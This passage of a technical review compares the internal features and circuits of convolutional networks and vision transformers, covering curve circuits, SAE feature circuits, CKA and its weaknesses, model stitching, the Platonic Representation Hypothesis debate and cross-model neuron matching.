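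This comes close to the standard in *Zoom In*, at least among CNNs. The weights connect counterpart features in a similar way, but the comparison covers only one step between layers, for one family of features. The input patterns are only loosely the same. In AlexNet they combine neurons from the first layer, whose filters apply directly to pixels, while in InceptionV1 they combine neurons from a later layer. Schubert and colleagues don't report how much of the weights the two patterns account for, which would help to show whether the networks differ in the rest of the weights.

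### Which units a circuit should connect

Comparing weights also depends on choosing the right features to connect. Gorton found curve features in the gaps between the ten curve neurons, so a diagram of those neurons alone leaves out part of the circuit. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the curve neurons all read from one continuous "curve manifold". Nick Cammarata, who led the original work on the curve circuit, is a co-author.

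The method replaces the single directions of an SAE with small blocks of directions. It selects active blocks by their overall strength and lets activity vary freely within each block. On artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes, the method's three versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution. A standard SAE recovered about 53% because it split each shape across several features.

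The simplest manifold for orientation is a circle, on which a curve at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A neuron that prefers angle $\beta$ can then compute

$$\cos(\theta - \beta) = \cos\beta\cos\theta + \sin\beta\sin\theta$$

In this picture, the response of each of the ten curve neurons is a function of the same two numbers. Further coordinates such as $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ would allow narrower lobes, and Fel and colleagues report additional components of this kind in InceptionV1.

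If they are right, the number of neurons and their exact angles are largely arbitrary. A network with sixteen curve neurons could use the same algorithm as InceptionV1 even though few of its neurons match the angles of InceptionV1's ten. Comparing individual weights would then understate how similar the networks are. The rotation equation above allows a better comparison, of how the weights depend on the angle between the earlier and the later curve.

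### Why a vision transformer has no matching grid of weights

In a CNN, the weight from a line detector two pixels to the left is the same number for every image. A ViT has no such number. Information moves between patches only through attention, and leaving aside the rescaling step, one attention head adds to patch $i$ the vector

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(x)\,M z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the vector at patch $j$, $M$ is a fixed learned matrix, and $A_{ij}(x)$ is the share of attention that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ on image $x$. The matrix $M$ determines what kind of information moves between patches, for example whether a line can contribute to a curve feature. The attention weights, which change with the image, determine where that information comes from. InceptionV1's curve circuit needs lines of the right orientation in the right places, so it depends on both the kind of information and its location.

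There are also many connections. With 196 patches, one head has $196^2 = 38{,}416$ attention weights per image. The residual stream can also carry a feature from one block to the next without any new computation, so an apparent connection between features in adjacent layers may just be the same information passing through.

### Feature circuits in three vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* simplifies the problem by leaving attention out of the diagram. Its circuits connect SAE features in the residual stream at one layer to SAE features at the next. Kim and colleagues average each feature's activation over all patches, so a feature has one value per image, and estimate the importance of a connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ as

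$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the output of interest, such as the score for a class, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. The formula estimates how much the output would change through $d$ if $u$ returned to its usual value. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the $k$ most important features, then the $k$ features in the layer before that matter most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

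Kim and colleagues evaluated the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness is the share of the model's output that a circuit reproduces on its own:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

If the full model gives a score of 10, an empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 8, faithfulness is $6/8$, or 75%. The published figures summarise the results over many values of $k$:

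| Model | Feature circuits | Neuron circuits | Random feature circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on labels | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

SAE features are clearly better units for building circuits than neurons here. The gap is less surprising if the neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status in a ViT. The scores also depend heavily on how one calculates the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs. Before Kim and colleagues applied a correction, feature circuits in the label-trained ViT reached 74.2% and neuron circuits only 26.3%. Two groups that calculated gradients differently might therefore report different circuits for the same model.

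Faithfulness measures the final output, so a circuit could score well even if its internal connections were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the chosen features at one layer and measured how much the chosen features in later layers fell. This score was about 54% for all three models, against 31% to 36% for random circuits. The connections seem to influence later features, although the advantage over chance is smaller than for faithfulness.

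### Curve and position circuits

The same method can explain a single feature if $m$ is that feature's activation instead of a class score. Kim and colleagues applied it to a feature in the label-trained ViT that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the first layer feed a line detector in the second, and line detectors feed a curve detector in the third. Curve and line detectors then combine into the more complex curve detector in the fourth. Kim and colleagues call this circuit "mechanistically similar" to those in InceptionV1, where the Circuits researchers had also described steps from contrast to line and from line to curve.

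They also traced a feature that responds to the left side of an object. First-layer features for particular positions combine into a broader position feature in the second layer, which contributes to the left-side feature. One of the other contributors is an error term, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so this circuit includes a component that nobody has interpreted.

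The steps in the curve circuit come in the same order in a ViT and a CNN. This similarity is not very surprising, because a network that starts from pixels and detects curves would probably detect contrast and lines along the way. The distinctive parts of the InceptionV1 circuit are the tangent arrangement, the inhibition by opposite curves, and the rotation of the weights across the family of curve detectors.

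Averaging over patches removes the information needed to check the tangent arrangement. A feature that fires whenever lines of three suitable orientations appear, in any arrangement across the image, could have the same diagram as a true curve detector, with three line features feeding one later feature. The radial tuning curves make it unlikely that the curve features work this way, but they describe the features' responses, not their wiring.

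The other two properties remain untested. Kim and colleagues describe no inhibitory connection from opposite curves, although averaging would not necessarily hide one. Testing rotation would require circuits for many members of the family, and they present only one in detail.

Because the method bypasses attention, it doesn't show how the ViT links lines to curves. Attention might collect lines from neighbouring patches, or an MLP might combine lines within a single patch. The gradient mixes these routes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures the roles of attention and the MLPs only indirectly. They also found that many strongly connected features point in similar directions in the residual stream, which they take as evidence that the residual connections preserve features across layers. Some of the link from "line" to "curve" could therefore be information carried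 forward from earlier layers, with little new computation.

The faithfulness scores do not settle these doubts, because they measure class predictions and not the activation of the curve feature.

### Circuits made of edges

Other recent work includes attention in the circuit. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) treats each attention head and each MLP as a node and looks for the connections between them that a ViT needs to recognise a class. This approach comes from research on language models.

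One method for finding circuits pairs each image with a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled in the background. It goes through the connections one at a time and replaces the information on each with what it would carry for the copy. If the class score hardly changes, the method drops the connection. In a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, the remaining circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class with under 10% of the connections.

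Related classes used similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers. Interventions on the circuits also had predictable effects. In OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, large misleading words placed on a picture changed the top prediction to the attacker's choice 39.1% of the time. Suppressing the circuit that carried this effect reduced the rate to 2.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not give the same pattern of protection.

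The more important result for universality is that circuits for the same class varied within one model. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted a class's circuit from different samples of images, the Jaccard index (the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit) was only 0.6 to 0.8. For circuits of equal size, this means that each shares about 75% to 89% of its connections with the other. They interpret the variation as redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. Some of it could also come from the search, which drops connections in sequence, so early decisions affect later ones. In either case, circuits from two networks cannot reasonably be expected to overlap more than circuits from the same network do.

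These circuits can't be compared directly with InceptionV1's. A CNN has no attention heads, and a connection between two heads shows that the model passes information between them, but not which features it passes. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the analysis of connections with an analysis of neurons to get both kinds of information.

### Whether the two architectures meet the standard

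The evidence does not yet meet the "same weight structure" standard across CNNs and ViTs. For curves, one example from one ViT shows a similar sequence of features, but there is no comparison of how the networks arrange those features in space. For high-low frequency detectors, the evidence among CNNs is strongest, but there is no ViT evidence to compare it with.

A direct test on curves looks feasible. Researchers could take a family of curve features in a ViT, keep the patches separate, and measure how each line or small-curve feature in a neighbouring patch affects them, averaged over many images. This would produce a grid of effective weights much like InceptionV1's. They could then check whether the positive values follow the curve, whether opposite curves inhibit, and whether the grid rotates from one feature to the next. The attention weights might vary too much between images for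 a stable grid to appear. The ViT would then have the same features as the CNN but build them differently.

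## Comparing whole layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers

To compare whole layers, a researcher shows the same images to two networks, records the activations of one layer in each, and calculates how similarly the two layers arrange the images. This works even though a ViT has no fixed grid of weights to compare with a CNN's. It also doesn't require knowing what any neuron detects. Working out a single family of features can take months, so skipping that step makes it practical to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another. However, a high similarity score doesn't identify the features two layers share.

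### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure for neural networks. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron in the first layer, and $Y$ the same for the second layer. After subtracting each neuron's average from its column, the standard linear version is

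$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the neurons of one layer vary together with the neurons of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. One can also start from the images. For each network, make a table of the dot products between every pair of images. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centering, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains.

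Take four images and two layers of two neurons each, where layer B is layer A rotated by 45 degrees:

| Image | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Each of the four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ is 2.83 or −2.83, so their squares add up to 32. The two norms in the denominator are both $\sqrt{32}$, so their product is also 32 and CKA is exactly 1. But the correlation between any neuron in A and any neuron in B is only 0.71 or −0.71, and the two neurons within each layer are uncorrelated.

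CKA stays the same when a layer is rotated, reflected, or rescaled as a whole, or when its neurons are reordered, but it can change when some directions are scaled more than others. If layer B were instead layer A with the first neuron's activations multiplied by 10, every neuron would correlate perfectly with its counterpart, but CKA would be 0.71.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately. They proved that any measure that also ignores stretching gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are images, provided the images' activations are linearly independent. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components, which is a reason to take the size of a direction into account.

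The cost is that small directions hardly count. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along a layer's $i$-th principal component, and $u_i$ lists where the images fall along it, scaled to unit length. Suppose two layers share one component with $\lambda = 10$ and each have ten more with $\lambda = 1$, none of them shared. CKA is then $100/110$, or 0.91, even though ten of the eleven components differ. A family of curve detectors that accounts for little of a layer's variance could be missing from one network without much effect on the score.

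### ResNets and ViTs layer by layer

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) was the first large comparison of the two architectures using CKA. It covered two CNNs, ResNet50x1 and the larger ResNet152x2, and four ViTs ranging from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. Most were trained to classify the about 300 million images in JFT-300M, so differences between them are unlikely to come from the data or the objective. Each CKA score used 10,240 images and was averaged over 20 repetitions.

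A ResNet's layers fell into clear stages, with quite different geometry in the early and late layers, while a ViT's geometry was much more uniform from the first layer to the last.

The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The highest ViT layers did not closely resemble any ResNet layers, which Raghu and colleagues think is because these ViT layers mainly work on the class token. In the largest pair, the lowest 100 layers of ResNet152x2 were most similar to the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14. These counts include intermediate steps such as normalisation, so 30 layers span far fewer than 30 transformer blocks. In the comparison of ViT-B/32 with ResNet50x1, however, the upper layers of the two models were most similar to each other.

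### Local and global attention

A ViT might need fewer layers to reach the same geometry because it can combine information from distant parts of an image immediately. To measure how far each attention head reaches, Raghu and colleagues calculated

$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(x)\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

where $A_{ij}(x)$ is again the attention that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their positions in pixels. A patch that gives half its attention to itself and half to a patch 100 pixels away has a distance of 50. Averaging over patches and 5,000 images gives one number per head. In the lowest blocks, some heads were local and others global, while in the highest blocks all of them were global.

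They then tested whether the global heads produce different features from the local ones. They sorted the heads of the first block by average attention distance, took subsets from the most local to the most global, and compared each subset's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA similarity fell steadily as the average distance grew. The local heads in an early ViT layer therefore most resemble a CNN, which also processes images locally.

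This local processing depends on the training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the early heads did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse than those trained on JFT-300M. They suggest that using local information early is important for strong performance. The experiment can't establish this by itself, since too little data could cause both the lack of local heads and the poor accuracy. But it does show that a ViT has to learn this resemblance to a CNN.

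### Skip connections and repeated blocks

The uniform geometry of ViTs comes instead from skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each block. ResNets have them too, but in ViTs the vectors they carry are larger relative to what each block adds. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4%.

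Two ViTs performed almost equally well despite having very different patterns of similarity between their layers. This matters for universality because it means good performance does not require one particular pattern.

In *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues (2026) found that the layers of newer ViTs such as DINOv2 form consecutive phases, with similar geometry inside each phase, which suggests that these models are not uniform throughout. They built a substitute for the Base model with two distinct blocks, each used several times in a row, and trained it to match the original's intermediate activations. A linear classifier on the substitute's output kept 96% of the accuracy it had with the original, or 98% when the substitute had three distinct blocks. So the similarity between neighbouring layers seems to reflect repetition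 in what they compute, as well as information carried forward unchanged. But the substitute had to learn its blocks, so the original's blocks may still differ in detail.

### Consequences for individual features

The match between lower layers agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that curve features are already present in the second layer of a ViT. It also suggests where to look for high-low frequency detectors, which appear about 30% of the way through several CNNs. If the lower half of a CNN corresponds proportionally to the lowest quarter of a ViT, the detectors should appear about 15% of the way through a ViT, or around the second of twelve blocks. This estimate is rough because researchers count layers differently and CNNs vary.

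Raghu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers of ViTs and ResNets compute their representations differently. One might take this as evidence against shared features, but a ViT layer could contain every feature of a CNN layer along with others of its own. Suppose a CNN layer has $d$ uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a ViT layer has the same $d$ plus $m$ unrelated ones. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d+m}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{d+m}}$$

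If the ViT has as many extra features as shared ones, CKA is 0.71 even though the ViT has every feature in the CNN. The results are harder to reconcile with strong universality. If early global heads produce features that a CNN's early layers can't compute, the two architectures don't have the same set of features at corresponding depths. This difference is expected under weak universality.

### Faults of CKA

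*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2023) examined how far these scores can be trusted. According to the summary in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), moving a subset of the images in activation space can change CKA considerably. A person can also manipulate the score, raising or lowering it arbitrarily without changing what the network does.

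The four-image example shows how this can happen. If layer A gains a third neuron that has activation 10 on the first image and 0 on the others, and no later layer uses that neuron, the network's output stays the same. But CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.53, because the main direction of variation now mostly reflects a single unusual image.

Small samples cause a separate error in the opposite direction. With $n$ images and two unrelated layers of $d$ neurons each, random activations of equal variance give a CKA of roughly

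$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 100 images and 900 neurons per layer, two layers with nothing in common would score about 0.9 on CKA without debiasing. A debiased version corrects this, and its scores can fall below zero. Raghu and colleagues used an approximation of an unbiased estimator, so this error is unlikely to explain their results. CKA's weighting towards high-variance directions still affects those results, and Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may miss finer differences.

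Different measures can also disagree about the same networks because each ignores different things. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note that the choice of measure can qualitatively change a study's conclusions, citing a 2021 evaluation by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt among other work.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher takes the first $k$ layers of network $f$, adds a new layer $h$, and continues with the later layers of network $g$:

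$$F(x) = g_m\big(\cdots g_{k+1}\big(h(f_k(\cdots f_1(x)))\big)\big)$$

Both networks stay fixed, and only $h$ is trained. This map is usually affine, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If the combined network performs well, $f$'s activations contain what $g$'s later layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main results. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched CNNs together and found that a network trained on ImageNet could work with one trained on Places, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers, but not later ones, were similar between networks trained on different datasets. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to show that models trained without labels align closely with models trained with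 them.

The weakness of stitching is that it is lenient. The map $h$ can undo any rotation or stretching, so both of the two-neuron examples above would count as perfect matches. It can also discard any information that $g$ doesn't use. Huh and colleagues describe a single linear map that connected a vision model to a language model well enough to produce good image captions, but few people would conclude that the two models have the same features. For this reason, Ciernik and colleagues treat stitching as a measure of compatibility rather than similarity in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024).

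Agreement in behaviour is an even more lenient test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which networks still agreed functionally although their internal representations were misaligned. A successful stitch between a CNN and a ViT would therefore be good evidence that the ViT's later layers can use the CNN's information, but weak evidence that both networks contain curve detectors. The stitch would also have to convert a grid of CNN activations into a sequence of patch vectors and a class token.

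### Architecture against training objective

Raghu and colleagues changed the architecture but kept the training objective the same. Most public vision models differ in both, so knowing which matters more is useful. Ciernik and colleagues used CKA to compare one late layer from each of 64 models on 23 image datasets. The models included CNNs and transformers, trained on images with class labels, images with captions, or unlabeled images.

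When the researchers mapped the models by similarity, those trained with captions clustered together, as did most of those trained without labels. The models did not obviously cluster by architecture. This seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' findings, but both results can be right if architecture affects similarity and the training objective affects it more. The comparison also covered only late layers, and local and global attention could make the architectures differ in early ones.

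The main question in this study was whether similarity measured on one dataset holds on another. Two models might agree about raccoons but disagree about sunflowers. For each pair of datasets, the researchers calculated

$$\rho\big(s_A, s_B\big)$$

where $s_A$ lists the CKA scores of all model pairs on dataset $A$, $s_B$ lists them for the same pairs on $B$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the lists. The average was 0.756, so the ranking of model pairs was mostly stable, but it varied considerably between pairs of datasets. Rankings were most consistent among models trained without labels and least consistent between label-trained and caption-trained models. CNNs and transformers did not differ significantly in consistency, although comparisons across the two were slightly less consistent.

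Ciernik and colleagues point out that their categories overlap. For example, only caption-trained models learned from the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k used labels. Their evidence that the objective matters more than architecture is good, but training each architecture with each objective on the same images would be a cleaner test.

Architecture can be the main influence on how similar networks are when the task is fixed. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA scores grouped recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, by architecture on each of three tasks. A study's conclusion about what drives similarity therefore depends partly on which factors it varies.

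### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make a broader claim than the Circuits researchers did. They propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive. The hypothesis concerns the geometry of whole layers, so it could be true even if individual neurons or circuits did not match.

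Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so training on more tasks should leave fewer ways for models to differ. Larger models can express more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the same best solution if one exists. Finally, deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger models, which would narrow the range of solutions further.

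Their main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each image, one finds the $k$ most similar images according to each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models in this way, using photographs from Places. The models differed in architecture, training objective and dataset. Models that performed well on a range of other visual tasks were more similar to one another than models that performed poorly were. This is some evidence that different architectures converge, but it doesn't isolate the difference between CNNs and ViTs because the objectives and datasets also varied.

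Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest overlap was about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. With $k = 10$, fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain. They also note that researchers often try to make models resemble people and choose designs that suit existing hardware, which could produce convergence for reasons unrelated to reality.

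*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity in this work holds only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. The result therefore depends on the measure, as does the comparison of ResNets and ViTs.

### The Aristotelian critique and the replies

Gröger and colleagues argue that two errors made global measures such as CKA appear to support convergence. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raises the score when there are few images. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

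Their correction shuffles the images of one model so that the pairs no longer correspond, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. If $\tau$ is a threshold that at most 5% of shuffled scores should exceed, and $s$ the real score, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

After correction, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When a study reports the best pair of layers, the correction also uses the best pair from each shuffled comparison, to account for the search.

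Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, since identical distances would imply identical neighbours.

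Koepke and colleagues question even the agreement about neighbours. They kept the 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million, and the overlap for $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased $k$ in proportion to the collection's size. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Pairs of models of the same type, such as DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, remained much more similar in the larger collections.

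In a further test on ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues found that three directions carried 80% of the weight in the CKA score between vision and language models. Agreement was highest when they used only these three directions and fell as they added smaller ones. In these real models, as in the earlier calculation, a few large shared components hid many small differences.

You and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, claim that models do converge globally if the comparison uses minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs, instead of exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared links in the model pairs they studied connect an input to its nearest neighbour. The tree comparison therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result.

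Shi and colleagues also dispute the Aristotelian correction. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. They attribute the collapse in neighbour overlap at least partly to scale, because an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among millions of images than among a thousand. They think many of the disagreements arise because researchers apply stronger and weaker tests to the same models. For instance, changing all distances while preserving their order leaves the neighbours the same but can lower CKA.

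Most of this debate is about comparing image models with text models, not CNNs with ViTs. Gröger and colleagues took the class token from every vision model, which excluded ordinary CNNs because they don't have one. Low agreement between images and captions is weak evidence about how similar two vision models are, since a caption leaves out much of what is in a photograph. The corrections would be useful for repeating the comparison by Raghu and colleagues. The repeat could use larger image collections and include pairs of ResNets trained from different random seeds, to show how much similarity to expect.

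A similarity score, however corrected, cannot show what the shared geometry represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that organising information in similar ways does not determine what the information is about, and so does not establish a single underlying reality. Two models could group the same images for different reasons and still score highly on CKA and neighbour overlap, just as neurons for fur and neurons for dogs' bodies fire on the same photographs. Distinguishing these reasons requires images in which the possible causes vary separately, as in the tests with drawn curves and artificial textures.

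## Matching single units and concepts across models

To find out which features two layers share, researchers can pair up single units. They show two networks the same images, record every unit's activations, and pair the units whose activations rise and fall together. The usual measure is the correlation

$$r_{uv} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{a_u(t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{b_v(t)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

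where $a_u(t)$ and $b_v(t)$ are the activations of unit $u$ in one network and unit $v$ in the other at position $t$. The sum covers all $N$ positions in all the images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two units respond identically apart from their scale and baseline.

Olah and colleagues used a fur detector and a dog detector to illustrate that units detecting different features can be highly correlated. Suppose each detector outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. Out of 1,000 image positions, 100 show dogs and another 20 show the fur of other animals. The dog detector fires at 100 positions and the fur detector at 120, so their correlation is 0.90. If other animals' fur appears at 200 positions instead of 20, the correlation falls to 0.51, although neither detector has changed. The correlation therefore depends on the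 choice of images, which matters for ImageNet because it contains about a hundred kinds of dog.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The easiest case for universality is networks with the same architecture and training data. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. The researchers then compared units in the same layer of different copies by correlating their activations over the whole validation set.

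Many units had a nearly perfect counterpart, but many others had none with a correlation above 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share without a counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

If nine in ten units of a layer have no close counterpart when only the seed changes, a similar failure between a CNN and a ViT reveals little about the architectures. The high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, part of the Circuits evidence, take their input from the first layer, so they belong to the part of the network where separately trained copies agree best.

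Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, a measure of how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's. The results were much the same, with seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

Some of the unmatched units may belong to groups that match as a whole. One network might use six units to represent faces and another five. One-to-one matching would then leave one unit unmatched, even though both groups contain the same information. To look for such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Clustering the units by correlation gave similar results. For example, four units in one network and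 three in another all responded to green objects.

In layers three to five the predictions were poor, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The fitting seems to have been partly responsible. For the fifth layer, the error was 0.484 without a penalty and 0.436 with a moderate one, even though a map without a penalty can do everything that a penalised map can. The experiment therefore can't show whether the 92% in the fourth layer arose because each copy learned its own features or because the copies spread the same features over different units.

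The same feature can also activate much more strongly in one copy than in another. In the second layer, a unit for horizontal lines in one copy had an average activation of 122, while similar units in two other copies averaged 27. This difference affects CKA but not correlation.

### Units shared by CNNs, transformers and image generators

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the search to networks with different architectures and tasks. It covers five models that analyse images and three that generate them:

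| Model | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | Class labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | CNN | Images without labels |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | CNN | Images with captions |
| DINO-ViT | ViT | Images without labels |
| MAE | ViT | Filling in hidden patches |
| BigGAN, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN-XL | Image generators | Producing realistic pictures |

The generators turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Their units have activation maps, as a classifier's do, so the researchers could generate a picture, show it to a classifier, and compare the two models' maps. They compared units from all layers and enlarged the smaller map when two maps differed in size.

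They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five most highly correlated units. They counted a generator unit as shared by all the chosen models if it had a partner in each one, and they grouped near-duplicates into clusters. With 1,600 generated pictures, this typically gave around 50 clusters, which they called concepts. For pictures of the tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone.

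The fifty matches show that some units correspond across CNNs and ViTs, including models trained without labels. Fifty is small compared with the 36,864 MLP units in a Base-sized ViT. However, the count doesn't measure how many features the models share, because the pictures often came from a single class and a concept had to appear in the generator as well as in all the other models.

The generators can also be used to test what a pair of units has in common. For a chosen pair, the researchers searched for latent codes that made the generator's unit reproduce its partner's activation map. For one pair that fired on a red hat, the resulting pictures shared the color red but not hats. This is the kind of evidence needed in the fur and dog example, because it separates two properties that occur together in the original photographs.

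In other tests, the researchers lowered a unit's target activation and searched for a new latent code. Beer disappeared from a glass and food from a plate, and a fountain's stream shrank. They changed the latent code because setting a unit's activation by hand produced flawed pictures in large generators, but changing the code affects every unit. The edits therefore show that the beer is absent when the unit's activation is low, but not that the unit alone produces it.

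The edits also test the generator more than the model it was matched with. A useful next step would be to show the edited pictures to each classifier and check that the partner unit stops activating while unrelated units do not. *Rosetta Neurons* acknowledges that its matches may be spurious, giving the example of a unit in StyleGAN-XL and its partner in DINO-ResNet50 that both activated where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue was not visible. The two units seem to share something, since they activated in the same wrong place, but "tongue" is probably the wrong name for it.

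### Chance matches and model size

Requiring two units to choose each other sounds strict, but it can produce many matches by chance. Suppose two networks have $n$ units each and all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. A pair is a mutual best match if its correlation is the largest of the $2n-1$ values in its row and column of the table. The expected number of such pairs is

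$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}$$

so with 1,000 units in each network, about 500 pairs would pass the test without having anything in common. Real activations need not behave like this, but only a control experiment can show how many chance matches they produce.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran two such controls in a follow-up to the earlier work. They shuffled one model's activations so that the positions no longer corresponded, which reduced the number of mutual best matches to between about 20 and 100. Networks with random, untrained weights also gave very few. The number of matches grew steadily with model size for trained networks but not in either control, so the matching method alone does not explain the matches between trained networks.

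The vision part of the study matched image generators with three families of ViTs: OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. The models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and the researchers used 50,000 generated images. The number of matched units grew in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would thus have about three to five times as many matched units, so the matched share of its neurons would be about a third to a half as large.

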